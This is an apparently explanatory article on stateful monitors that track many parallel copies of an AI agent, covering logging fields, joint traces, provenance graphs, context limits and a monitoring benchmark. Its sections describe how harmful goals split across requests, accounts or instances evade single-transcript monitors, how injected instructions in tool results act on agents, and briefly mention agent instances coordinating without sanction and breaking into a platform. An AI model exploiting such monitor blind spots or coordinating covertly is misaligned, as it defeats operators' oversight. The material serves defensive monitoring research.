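# Monitors with memory across many instances of a deployed AI agent

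## Why a monitor may need to see more than one transcript

A monitor with memory is a safety system for companies that run many copies of one AI agent at the same time. It reads what the copies do and judges each new action using information it has kept from earlier and parallel work. Researchers usually call it a stateful monitor. A company might want one because several copies can cause harm together even when each copy's own actions are harmless.

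An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. At each step the model reads the conversation so far and produces either text or a tool call, a request to do something outside the conversation, such as opening a file or sending an email. The program carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation, and repeats the loop. An agent instance is one running copy of the agent, with its own task and context. A company may run thousands of instances of the same agent at once, and unless somebody connects them, no instance has access to what the others are doing. An instance's transcript is the record of its messages, tool calls and results. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). A single long transcript can fill it.

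A monitor is a separate system that reads what an agent does and flags or blocks harmful actions. It is often another language model with instructions for judging those actions. The operator, meaning the company that runs the agent, has to be able to rely on the monitor. If the operator suspects the agent, a second copy of the same model may not be reliable, because it may share the agent's flaws. Researchers therefore use the term "trusted monitor" for a monitor that the operator has grounds to believe will not work against them. A trusted monitor is often a weaker model than the agent, so it may have difficulty following the agent's work.

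### View, cadence and score

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by three design choices. The view is the part of the transcript that the monitor sees, which may be the latest message alone or everything up to that point. The cadence is when the monitor judges, for instance after every message or only after the agent's own messages. The scoring function turns the view into a suspicion score, a number for how likely an action is to be harmful. The Oxford group used a scale from 1 to 10 and, for the models it ran on its own machines, averaged five answers per score.

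The monitor raises a flag as soon as the score reaches a threshold. Operators set that threshold to limit flags on harmless work, because every flag interrupts somebody or takes up a reviewer's time. Pramod and colleagues capped their monitors' false positive rate (the share of harmless transcripts flagged) at 10% and then measured recall (the share of harmful transcripts flagged).

A bad choice on any of the three can ruin a monitor. Cadence limits how early a flag can come, so a monitor that judges once each evening cannot stop a data leak at noon. Scoring can also have a large effect. The Oxford group compared two monitors that both read the whole transcript so far. One rated the intent of the tasks taken together, and the other rated the agent's current action, but only after the agent's own messages. On attacks in which a malicious instruction reaches the agent inside a tool's result,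 the monitor that rated intent ranked a harmful transcript above a harmless one about 52% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The monitor that rated actions did so 98.5% of the time.

The design choice that matters most here is how much the monitor sees. Suppose someone divides a harmful goal *h* into a series of requests, none of which amounts to the goal by itself. For a monitor that sees only the latest message *m*ₜ, P(*h* | *m*ₜ) ≈ 0. For a monitor that also sees the preceding history *τ*ₜ₋₁, P(*h* | *τ*ₜ₋₁, *m*ₜ) approaches 1. This is an argument for reading whole transcripts, and Pramod and colleagues extend it to multiple instances. Someone can spread the requests over several instances, so that no single transcript amounts to the goal but the transcripts together do. A monitor that reads every transcript in full, but separately, can then miss the goal just as a monitor that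 reads single messages does.

### Three permitted steps

In a hypothetical case, a company surveys its staff and promises that nobody will be able to match replies to names. One instance of its office agent is making charts and saves the replies in a shared folder, each under a respondent code. A second is sending gift vouchers to participants and saves a table in the same folder that matches respondent codes to staff numbers. A third is updating the phone list and saves a file there that matches staff numbers to names. The company's rules permit each step, but anyone who opens the folder can now work out who wrote each reply, which breaks the company's promise.

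A single-transcript monitor judges each transcript on its own, so it cannot catch this, however capable its model. The transcript about charts contains no names, the one about vouchers contains no replies, and the one about the phone list contains neither replies nor codes. Lowering the threshold for flagging would only make the monitor flag chart-making in general.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) shows formally that safety is not compositional for agents that can send each other messages, meaning that a system can be unsafe even if every agent in it is safe. The paper constructs pairs of agents that are each safe on every input but form an unsafe system. It also observes that a group of agents is itself a bigger agent, which suggests that the group is the right thing to judge. The construction shows that such pairs can exist, but not how often they occur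 in practice.

Fixed rules can miss a forbidden combination of actions when it is spread across sessions. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a design in which the operator lists forbidden combinations of permitted action types. The infrastructure records the types an agent has already used and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. The paper proves that no sequence of individually permitted actions can bring about a prohibited outcome if, for each such outcome, the list includes at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires. The proof is sound, but each record covers only one session. In the survey case, each of the three sessions has only one harmless entry, so no record contains a forbidden pair. Pooling the records would go some way towards a monitor with memory, but the operator would still have to think of every forbidden combination in advance.

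### How harmless pieces come together

The three files could have ended up in that folder for quite different reasons, and the evidence a monitor can use to connect them depends on the reason.

An employee who wants to know who has criticised her might split the job among three instances of an agent, using a different account for each. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies a more serious version, in which an attacker divides a cyberattack over many user accounts so that each transcript looks like ordinary engineering. The paper's single-transcript monitor caught such attacks only about a fifth as often as earlier kinds. If a supervisor agent hands out the pieces, its transcript contains every request, which is why Pramod and colleagues call it the natural place to watch. But the operator must have that transcript, and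 in the tests by Brown and colleagues the monitor had access only to the workers' transcripts.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real case that the company encountered in September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty organisations and got into a handful of them. The attackers' framework broke the operation into small technical tasks, each of which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation", and gathered the results across many sessions. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as it identified them.

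It is not entirely clear how Anthropic noticed the misuse. Brown and colleagues write that the company found it by combining evidence from separate sessions, but Anthropic itself reports only that the sustained nature of the attack eventually triggered detection. That is consistent with a monitor that combines evidence across transcripts, but equally consistent with one that flagged a few very busy accounts. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, often several per second. The case is good evidence that the pieces of an attack can look innocent, but much weaker evidence that memory across transcripts exposed this one.

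When a person sends all the pieces from one account, a monitor can link them by that account. Pieces sent from many accounts may still share something less obvious. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. One typical prompt asked for careful, well-grounded data analysis, and it revealed the campaign only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. Those it attributes to Moonshot were harder to recognise as one operation because they were of many types, and Anthropic made the connection through request metadata. This evidence comes from Anthropic's description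 of its own detection, which doesn't include any campaigns it missed.

Sometimes the operator has no access to part of the evidence. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that ran more than 4,700 AI personas on dating apps it advertised as fully human, reaching at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Each conversation read like ordinary role-play, and the deception was "not visible from inside any exchange". Anthropic still found the scheme, but the studio used other companies' models for other parts of it, so a memory covering only one company's transcripts could not have contained all the evidence.

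Now suppose the instances arranged this themselves, without the curious employee. One left a note in the folder asking for the voucher table, and another supplied it. This is unsanctioned coordination, in which instances work together in a way their operator did not allow. It became widely known in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. If all the instances run under the operator's own account, a monitor can't use the account to work out which ones are coordinating. But instances with separate contexts need a shared system where they can leave messages or files for one another, such as a file store, code repository, package server or other service that several instances can read or change. A monitor can therefore look for instances that used the same shared system. This won't always work, because copies of one model may make the same choice in the same situation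 without communicating.

In the survey case, most likely nobody intended harm, and three people gave three instances legitimate tasks whose files ended up in the same folder. Amounts that are each permitted can also add up to more than an overall limit. If forty instances each place an order for 400 euros, where the rules permit 500, a department with 10,000 euros for the month has spent 16,000. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a paper on AI agents in regulated finance, distinguishes six ways in which locally correct behaviour can produce a bad combined result. In one of them, the agents need no contact with each other. They react to the same signals, and their separate decisions together exclude a group of people or concentrate risk.

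Innocent actions of this sort can sometimes be linked through a shared resource, such as the budget or the folder, but not always. Loan refusals, for example, may come from unconnected accounts and share no files. Each may have a defensible reason, so the fault appears only in the total. Scoring each action for suspicion doesn't help, because no single action is suspicious. The monitor has to count whatever the limit applies to, such as money spent or applicants refused.

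### The path of an action through the monitor

If the operator controls all the instances, the simplest remedy would be to merge every transcript in time order and have the monitor read the whole record. Pramod and colleagues note that this merged record is formally still a transcript, so view, cadence and score apply to it as before. But thousands of transcripts do not fit into a context window, and if the monitor rereads everything at each new message, the total reading grows with the square of the number of messages. A monitor with memory substitutes for that complete reading and uses less compute.

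If the other two files are already in the folder when the second instance in the survey case saves its voucher table, the monitor can connect all three. It first records what the instance did, when, for which account and on which file, along with the suspicion score for that action alone. It links this record to others by account, resource or similar content. Because the store of records keeps growing, the monitor compresses it, keeping short summaries instead of full transcripts. It retrieves the few earlier actions relevant to the new one, here those that produced the other two files, and adds up their suspicion scores or quantities. If the total is high enough, a cross-instance judge, a model that reads evidence from several transcripts, decides whether the actions form one harmful effort. The monitor may then let the new action through, block it or call a person to look.

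Brown and colleagues built a system that works in much the same way. A standard monitor gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Another model converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts with similar meanings have embeddings close together. The system groups requests with nearby embeddings into clusters and records each cluster's average embedding, called the centroid. It compares each new embedding with every centroid. If the nearest centroid is close enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its centroid a little; otherwise, the request starts a new cluster. Each cluster keeps a list of its earlier requests and their scores, with duplicates removed.

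The system calls the cross-instance judge for only a minority of requests. It does so when the new request scores high by itself, though not high enough for outright refusal, or when the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a threshold that the researchers tuned beforehand. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review that none of them would trigger alone. The judge reads the new request alongside the most suspicious earlier ones, then allows or refuses the new request.

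This system would probably fail on the survey case. Charts, vouchers and phone lists are different subjects, so the three requests would likely land in three clusters, and none would have a score worth adding. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their method generally depends on the pieces leaving enough related evidence for clustering to find. A record of which instance wrote to which folder would connect the three files immediately, whatever they were about, if the monitor had kept the folder's name.

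## Recording actions and linking them across instances

While an instance is working, nobody knows which details of its actions will matter later. In the survey case, the detail that mattered was the name of a folder. The monitor therefore has to store the same details for every action, even those that look harmless.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents have done, describes logs that record typed events, such as user requests, tool calls, tool results, memory writes and messages between agents, rather than free text alone. To link instances, a monitor needs nine details of each tool call: the time; the instance that made the call; the parent instance that started it, if any; the account the calling instance worked for; its task; the credential, such as a key or password, that gave it access; the call itself; the resource the call read or changed; and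 the result.

The record should contain each tool call with its arguments, because a short description can omit much of what the agent did. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives the invented example of a request labelled "Schedule follow-up emails" that runs five tools, one of which queries a customer database of 50,000 records. If the log contains only the label, the monitor can't connect this request to another instance that used the same database.

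### A log of six actions

The log below covers about five minutes in a variant of the survey case. Lena, who runs the survey, starts instance 31 to make charts and instance 32 to send vouchers. Instance 32 needs names for the vouchers, so it starts instance 33, which updates the phone list under the IT desk's account.

| Row | Time | Instance | Parent | Account | Task | Credential | Tool call | Resource | Result |
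|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00:12 | 31 | none | Lena | charts | key 1 | write | survey/replies | saved code, reply |
| 2 | 09:04:40 | 32 | none | Lena | vouchers | key 2 | write | survey/codes | saved code, staff number |
| 3 | 09:05:03 | 32 | none | Lena | vouchers | key 2 | start instance | instance 33 | running |
| 4 | 09:05:04 | 33 | 32 | IT desk | phone list | key 1 | read | staff directory | staff number, name, phone |
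| 5 | 09:05:30 | 33 | 32 | IT desk | phone list | key 1 | write | survey/names | saved staff number, name |
| 6 | 09:05:31 | 32 | none | Lena | vouchers | key 2 | read | survey/names | staff number, name |

The instance field only groups each instance's own actions, which a single-transcript monitor can do anyway. The parent field links the phone-list instance to the voucher instance. The account field links the voucher instance to the chart instance, because Lena started both. Together these two fields link all three instances, but neither would link any of them if three employees had started the instances separately.

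The credential field connects the chart instance to the phone-list instance because both used key 1, but that match means little if every office agent opens the file store with that key. Only the resource field connects all three instances by itself, because rows 1, 2 and 5 are writes to the same folder. The monitor has to compare folders rather than full file names, because the file names differ.

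The remaining fields help a monitor judge whether the connection matters. The result field shows which columns each file contains, and therefore that somebody could match the replies to names. That would be impossible if the write in row 5 had failed. The task field gives a monitor reason to question row 5, since updating a phone list doesn't obviously require a file in the survey folder. The tool call shows which way the data moved, and the time shows that the voucher instance read the names a second after the phone-list instance saved them.

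### The joint trace

Pramod and colleagues precisely define the merged record of several agents, which they call the joint trace. Each agent *A*ⱼ has its own transcript *τ*⁽ʲ⁾. Suppose agent *A*₁ sends a request *c* to agent *A*₂. The transcript of *A*₁ records this message as (*A*₁, *L*, *c*), where *L* is some outside party. The transcript of *A*₂ records it as (*U*, *A*₂, *c*), where *U* is the user, because *A*₁ has taken the user's place. The reply *c*′ appears as (*A*₂, *U*, *c*′) in the transcript of *A*₂ and as (*L*, *A*₁, *c*′) in the transcript of *A*₁.

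To merge the transcripts, the operator uses the parent field to identify *L* in the first transcript as *A*₂ and *U* in the second as *A*₁. The operator then takes the union of all the transcripts, *τ*⁽¹⁾ ∪ … ∪ *τ*⁽ᵖ⁾, and sorts the messages by time. Every internal message appears twice, once as sent and once as received. In the survey log, the request that started the phone-list instance would appear at 09:05:03 as a message from the voucher instance and at 09:05:04 as a message to the phone-list instance.

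When one instance sends a request to another, the request appears in both transcripts. A monitor that adds up suspicion scores must count it only once. The duplicates are also useful for checking the record. If one transcript shows a message being sent and no other shows it arriving, either the message was lost or part of the record is missing.

All this assumes the operator controls every agent. If another company's agent updates the phone list, Pramod and colleagues treat it as an ordinary external party whose side of the exchange can't be observed. The voucher transcript still contains the request and the reply, but it doesn't show which files the outside agent opened, which credentials it used, or whether it passed the job to another agent.

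The operator may still be able to record what the outside agent does to the operator's own systems. If that agent saves a file in the survey folder, the file store can log the write, along with the account and credential used. The operator would then still have row 5, though the instance and task fields would probably be empty. It would still have row 4 only if it also owned the staff directory and the directory kept a log.

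### Putting simultaneous actions in order

The joint trace depends on putting actions in the right order, which is difficult when many agents act at once on different machines. If the clock on the phone-list instance's machine ran two seconds fast, row 5 would show the time 09:05:32. The log would then show the voucher instance reading a file before anyone had saved it.

Asking every instance what it is doing "now" doesn't solve the problem either, because the answers come from slightly different moments. Suppose a monitor gets the voucher instance's answer at 09:05:02, before it has started anything, and the phone-list instance's answer at 09:05:10. Combining the answers gives a state the system could never have been in, where the phone-list instance is running and its record names a parent, but no instance has started it.

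Mani Chandy and Leslie Lamport published the classic method for taking a snapshot of computers that exchange messages but have no shared clock in 1985. One computer records its own state, then sends a marker to every computer it can message before sending anything else. When another computer receives its first marker, it records its own state and passes the marker on in the same way. It also records the messages that arrive on each of its other incoming connections until a marker arrives on that connection, so that the snapshot includes messages that were still in transit.

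The method requires that messages on each connection arrive complete and in the order sent. The snapshot may not match the system at any single moment, but it shows a state the system could have passed through, and it never contains an effect without its cause. In the example, the marker from the voucher instance would arrive before the request that starts the phone-list instance, so the snapshot would include neither the request nor the work that followed.

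*Stateful Monitoring and Responsible Deployment of AI Agents* (Biswas, 2025) outlines a snapshot method that uses logs and synchronised clocks instead of markers. Each agent's log manager records the agent's state changes and the messages it sends and receives. To take a snapshot for time *t*, the monitor reads the first agent's log up to *t*, finds the agents it called, and repeats the process for each of them. If the monitor relies on message timestamps, it reads the called agents' logs up to *t* plus the skew (the possible difference between clocks).

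Biswas doesn't test the method, and it would miss an instance in the survey case. A monitor starting from the voucher instance would find the phone-list instance through row 3, but not the chart instance, which Lena started separately. The operator would need a complete list of starting points. Agents also choose other agents as they run, so nobody can write down the whole tree beforehand.

A snapshot is best for questions whose answer stays "yes" once it becomes "yes", such as whether three agents have all finished. Biswas notes that a snapshot can't guarantee an answer to questions about how states relate, such as what agent A was doing when agent B reached a certain point. A monitor with memory often has to answer questions like these, such as whether the names file was already in the folder when the voucher instance looked. This is a good reason to keep the whole event log rather than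 a snapshot every few minutes.

Cause and effect can sometimes show the order of two actions when clocks cannot. The voucher instance could not have read the names before somebody saved them, so row 5 must come before row 6 whatever the clocks show. If no message or file connects two actions, and their recorded times differ by less than the possible clock error, the monitor should treat their order as unknown.

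### Links by identifier and by parent

Software engineers faced a similar problem before AI agents existed. One click on a website may set off work in dozens of separate programs, and an engineer looking for a fault has to find all of it. *Traces*, a guide from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for recording what software does, describes the usual approach. Each unit of work produces a record called a span, which contains a start time, an end time, its own identifier, the identifier of its parent span, and a trace identifier shared by all spans from the same request.

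This works only if programs pass the identifiers along. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines a header that carries a 16-byte identifier for the trace and an 8-byte identifier for the calling step. If the voucher instance sends this header when it starts the phone-list instance, the monitor can link the two without guessing, even if they use different accounts and write about different subjects.

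The link can break when software fails to pass it on. Dapr, a tool for connecting programs, creates a new trace identifier when a request arrives without one, according to its *W3C trace context overview*. Under the W3C standard, software should also restart the trace when it can't read the header's version. In both cases the work continues normally, but the monitor gets two traces that look unrelated.

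Many companies also record only a sample of their traces. The W3C standard mentions keeping one in 100, since recording everything can become too expensive under heavy traffic. That may be enough to find a common fault, but not to connect rare actions. If three people start the three survey instances separately and the system samples each trace independently at that rate, the chance of keeping all three is one in a million.

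Current agent software doesn't always record the parent correctly. AgentEnsemble's *OpenTelemetry Tracing Fidelity*, a design note for a small agent framework, says that when a worker agent delegates again, the event has no identifier for the delegation above it, so the recorded tree has fewer levels than the actual delegations did. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans*, a proposal from the developers of a website system, says that every program reading its agent records has to decode undocumented labels. The developers had just added a label that no existing program could read.

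OpenTelemetry is developing common names for agent records. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that as of 21 August they were still marked as in development and had no official release. The table below compares the nine fields with OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* from before the move, and with the tool-call fields in the documentation of Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software.

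| Field | Closest standard entry | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | start and end of each span | any guarantee that clocks agree |
| Instance | conversation identifier | the agent identifier may be the same for many copies |
| Parent instance | parent span | a field that names the parent agent |
| Account | none in the agent conventions | the whole field |
| Task | message text, if the operator turns it on | a separate task field |
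| Credential | none in the agent conventions | the whole field |
| Tool call | call identifier and arguments | nothing essential |
| Resource | data source identifier | a name that all systems share |
| Result | result of the tool call | nothing essential |

An operator can add the missing fields, because a span accepts any named value. But when work crosses from one company's software to another's, the second company may use different names for the same fields or leave them out, and each model provider has only its own transcripts. The company that uses both providers can more easily join the records if both pass on the same trace identifier.

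Accounts and credentials are also exact identifiers, but when many instances share one, a match may tell the monitor nothing about whether their actions are related. If 5,000 instances use one key, that key links about 12.5 million pairs of instances. The monitor should therefore give more weight to a credential that few instances use. Issuing a separate credential to each instance would help more, because the file store's log would then show which instance made each change.

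### Links by shared resource

Trace identifiers don't help when people start the tasks separately. OpenTelemetry can link spans in different traces, for example when one program leaves a job in a queue and another picks it up later. But the program that creates the link has to know the earlier span's identifier, which an ordinary file doesn't contain.

Security researchers have an older way to make this connection, called a provenance graph. An operating system can log every time a program starts another program or reads or writes a file. *Minos* (2026), a paper on reconstructing attacks from such logs, defines the graph as having nodes for things such as programs and files, and edges for the dependencies between them. After an alarm, an analyst can start at a suspicious file and trace back to the program that wrote it, then to whatever that program had read, and so on towards the origin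 of the attack.

The same method works on the survey log if instances take the place of programs. An analyst can trace the names file back to the phone-list instance, then to the staff directory and the voucher instance that started the job. The trace doesn't reach the chart instance, because nothing it did caused the names file to exist. The files are dangerous because they are in the same folder, which a graph of causes alone doesn't show. The monitor has to add the folder as a node, then look for instances whose writes ended up there.

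Such a graph can also contain too many connections. If an instance reads a hundred files and then writes one, any of the hundred might have influenced what it wrote. *Minos* uses language models to judge which events matter, and reports more faithful and more compact reconstructions than earlier methods on 14 attack scenarios. These results are encouraging, but they come from operating system logs. It is harder to tell which files mattered in an agent's log, because the model's context may mix material from every file it has opened.

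*AgentTrails* (2026) builds provenance graphs directly from agent transcripts. It links two steps when one used something the other produced, and it rejects any link that would run backwards in time. If an agent repeats a step in a loop, the graph shows a repeated activity, so it never contains a cycle. It can then join graphs from several transcripts by matching similar activities. The system is meant to help people check and reuse agents' work, so the paper is evidence that such graphs are practical to build, not that they catch harm.

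Linking instances by resource fails when the same resource has different names. OpenTelemetry recommends that the data source identifier follow the name used by the AI system rather than the name used by the external store. Two agent systems could therefore record the same database under two names, and a monitor comparing identifiers would miss the connection. The operator can avoid this by also recording the store's own name for each resource. Resources that nearly everyone uses, such as a company's standard document template, cause the opposite problem by linking unrelated instances.

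### Links by similar content

When identifiers are missing and the instances share no resource, the monitor can still link them by comparing what they wrote or asked for. Brown and colleagues' clusters rely on this kind of link. It can work even after a change of account, a lost trace identifier or a switch between providers, if somebody has both transcripts. Embeddings make it practical to search a large store of records for matches.

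Similar wording is the least certain basis for linking actions. Copies of one model tend to phrase things alike, so two unrelated chart-making jobs may look more similar than two parts of one harmful effort. In the survey case, comparing the data may work better than comparing the wording, because the files share columns of codes and staff numbers. *AgentTrails* searches for candidate links partly in this way, using identifiers, compact summaries of values and the structure of the data as well as meaning. It uses a language model only to refine or explain ambiguous links.

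The graph in *AgentTrails* also keeps exact links separate from links based on meaning and from changes made by the language model. A monitor with memory needs the same separation. If the cross-instance judge receives three records marked only as "related", it can't distinguish instances that wrote to the same folder from instances that used similar words. If the record includes each link's type, the judge can give more weight to a shared folder than to similar wording, and a reviewer can remove a wrong guess without losing the links based on logged facts.

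## Fitting many histories into a limited context

Suppose a company runs 1,000 instances and each takes 200 actions a day. If an action and its result take up 500 tokens, one instance produces 100,000 tokens a day and all 1,000 produce 100 million. A context window of one million tokens can hold ten complete transcripts, or 1% of the total.

Judging the actions as they happen requires far more reading than that. Pramod and colleagues measure a monitor's reading by adding up the tokens in its view each time it gives a score. For one instance, a monitor that reads only the latest action each time reads 100,000 tokens in total. A monitor that rereads the whole transcript so far at every action reads 500 + 1,000 + … + 100,000 tokens, or about 10 million. Rereading the merged record of all 1,000 instances at each of their 200,000 actions would require reading about 10 trillion tokens. A context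 window a hundred times larger would hold the record but wouldn't reduce this total.

### Whether more text helps when it fits

A company with ten instances could give its monitor everything. There is good evidence that the monitor would then miss more.

*Classifier Context Rot*, by Martin and Roger, tests whether monitors suffer from context rot, the decline in the quality of a model's output as its context fills up. The researchers added 800,000 tokens of harmless programming work to the start of transcripts in which a coding agent does something subtly harmful. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 then missed the harmful action 2 to 30 times more often than in the original transcripts. The prompts kept false positives on clean transcripts below 2%, but the researchers did not measure the rate more exactly, so the figures are better for comparing one model at two context lengths than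 for comparing different models.

*Classifier Context Rot* also reports that detection was worst when the harmful action was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 harmless tokens before it and 100,000 after, a model without extended reasoning caught only 5% of cases. Detection declined much less for Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning. Reminding the monitor after each tool call to look for harmful actions helped with obvious cases but not with subtle ones. Checking the transcript at several points also helped, because the harmful action was still recent at one of those checks.

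All the harm in these tests was in one short passage. The researchers suggest that harm spread over the whole context could be harder to detect. A monitor with memory has to deal with harm spread in this way, so the results are probably too optimistic for such a monitor.

*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a general test of long-context performance, evaluated 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to one million tokens. Raising the maximum length from 128,000 tokens to one million lowered the overall score by 24.3% on average, ranging from 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 60.5% for GLM-4.7 without reasoning. Each score averages over all lengths up to the maximum, so performance at one million tokens was presumably lower still. Scores fell most for finding particular passages and answering questions from documents. GPT-5.2's score for finding passages fell from 88 to 47, while its score for learning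 from examples in the prompt stayed near 98. A monitor has to find passages in this way when it needs three lines out of several thousand.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that models did worse on long inputs even when they could retrieve all the relevant information and the researchers had removed every distraction. The study covers only five models and four tasks. If its result holds generally, better search inside a long context won't fully make up for the context's length, and the monitor needs a shorter input.

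Long inputs can also lead a model to invent things. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median accuracy of 26 models was 10.4 percentage points lower at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000. Most of the models also made up answers more often when asked about things that were not in the documents. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate of invented answers rose from 42% to 54%. A monitor with this fault might report a link between two instances that had nothing to do with each other. One model showed no decline, so the effect isn't inevitable.

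*The Oversight Gap* (2026) comes closest to addressing the problem of several transcripts. Its transcripts, which run from 2 to 64 turns, are statistically identical in harmful and harmless cases, so no monitor can distinguish the cases using only one transcript. Monitors given one transcript scored at chance at every length, between 49.6% and 50.3%. Giving monitors a pair of transcripts and the rule to apply worked, but unevenly. Two of the seven monitors were nearly perfect on short sessions and barely better than chance on long ones, and their short-session results didn't predict this drop. An operator therefore has to test its monitor at the session length it will use. Most of the models in these studies date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

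The operator could instead divide the record into batches and give each batch to a separate model call. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (2025) finds that splitting a long input should help with tasks that do not require combining facts from across the whole input. The survey case does require this, so the monitor would have to decide what information to pass from one batch to the next.

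### Four ways to shorten the record

The six-row log of the survey case is short enough to follow through each method. Rows 1, 2 and 5 record the writes that put the replies, the voucher table and the names file in the survey folder. The table shows what a monitor might have in memory after each write. The wording of the entries is invented.

| Method | After row 1 | After row 2 | After row 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
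| Recent window of three actions | row 1 | rows 1 and 2 | rows 3, 4 and 5 |
| Rolling summary | Agent is making charts for the staff survey. | Agents are making charts and sending vouchers for the staff survey. | Agents are making charts, sending vouchers and updating a phone list. |
| Quotations | none | "saved code, staff number" | "saved code, staff number"; "saved staff number, name" |
| Ledger | Survey folder links code to reply. | It also links code to staff number. | It also links staff number to name, so replies lead to names. |

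A recent window stores the last few actions in full, dropping the oldest as each new one arrives. This takes little compute, needs no model to maintain it, and preserves exact wording. But it discards actions by age alone, regardless of importance. By the time the names file appears, the window no longer contains the replies or the codes.

Enlarging the context window adds little history per instance when many instances share it. A window of a million tokens holds 2,000 actions of 500 tokens each, or two actions per instance if 1,000 instances work at the same speed. Giving each instance its own window would keep more of its history, but the monitor would then have 1,000 texts to compare.

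A rolling summary is a text of limited length that a model rewrites after each action. The new summary is *S*ₜ = *f*(*S*ₜ₋₁, *m*ₜ), where *f* is the summarising model, *S*ₜ₋₁ the old summary and *m*ₜ the new action, so the model never has to reread the full transcript. Programmers do much the same by hand. Willison (2025) quotes the Hacker News comment that coined "context rot", whose writer regularly summarised a long session and started a new one from the summary. At 500 tokens each, summaries of 1,000 instances take up 500,000 tokens and fit into the context window together.

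Each summary omits details that seemed unimportant when it was written, and the model can't recover them later because each new summary builds on the one before. In the survey case, the summary still has the subject of every task but not the column names, which were the only sign of a problem.

Summaries may also influence the verdict. Pramod and colleagues tried a monitor in which one model role read the untrusted material and another gave the verdict. On split tasks, about a quarter of the harmless transcripts received the highest possible score. According to a follow-up check, most of this was due to the reading role's summary, which had primed the other role to expect harm. The evidence is indirect because that monitor did not keep a rolling summary over many instances. But a rolling summary could plausibly mislead a judge in the same way if it said "credential access" where the transcript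 had an ordinary login.

In extraction, an extractor model copies out, word for word, the passages of a transcript that bear on whether the agent is behaving suspiciously. A separate evaluator then reads only those quotations and a description of the task, and gives a score. In the version that Pramod and colleagues tested, the extractor looked for at least five quotations within a limit of 900 tokens and started afresh at every agent message. They adapted the design from Arike and colleagues, who had found that monitors often do better when shown less. At the 900-token limit, one set of quotations for each of 1,000 instances comes to 900,000 tokens, which only just fits in the context window.

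The method loses the text around each quotation and everything the extractor skips. In the table, the extractor skips row 1 because saving survey replies to make charts is not suspicious. An extractor that read all three transcripts together might well quote that row, but the transcripts would all have to fit in its context. Extraction shortens the evaluator's input but not the extractor's. A monitor could read less by keeping its old quotations and extracting only from new text, but it would then never reread an old line whose meaning had changed.

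A ledger is a list of short entries, each recording one fact and the instance, time and resource it came from. After each action, the monitor adds an entry, amends an existing one or leaves the ledger unchanged. The entries stay separate, so adding one doesn't make the earlier ones less precise, and a reviewer can trace each entry to the action behind it. In the survey case, the ledger records which kinds of data each folder links together, and the third entry completes the chain of links from a reply to a name.

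That success depends on the designer choosing in advance which ordinary facts to record, because everything else is lost. A ledger that accepted only facts that looked suspicious at the time would have had nothing from row 1, and perhaps nothing from row 5. A ledger also keeps growing. If each instance adds ten entries of 50 tokens a day, 1,000 instances fill a million-token window in two days, after which the monitor has to select entries by similarity or some other link.

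According to Pramod and colleagues, a 2026 study by Hills and colleagues found that a monitor with a running record of suspicion caught a harmful side task spread over several pieces of work, while monitors that were only shown more history missed it.

### The Oxford benchmark

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues compares monitors that read the current message, the full history or extracts. It contains 6,219 transcripts of four kinds:

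- 1,165 split tasks, in which a user makes a series of requests. In 582 of them the requests add up to a harmful goal, which takes between three and thirteen requests and typically seven. The other 583 are harmless.
- 582 harder versions of the harmful split tasks, with harmless requests in between.
- 2,828 injection transcripts, in which a tool's result contains a malicious instruction. The agent follows it in 1,881 and ignores it in 947, which count as harmless.
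- 1,644 refusals, which copy a harmful split task up to a certain point and end with the agent declining to go on.

The material came from two earlier public datasets. Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google, completed the transcripts and made up the results of the tools it called, so no tool ran. The transcripts are short compared with those in the long-context studies. Harmful split tasks average 30 messages, and the harder versions average 42.

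The Oxford group ran 17 monitor configurations. Three used guard models, which are trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The other 14 prompted general models. Of these, one read only the agent's current message, two read the full history, and one used extraction. Nine reused prompts from an earlier study of split tasks and read only what the user and the tools had written. The last adapted one of those nine prompts to judge the agent's own action. The group ran all 14 on Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B, and some or all of the three simplest on eight other models.

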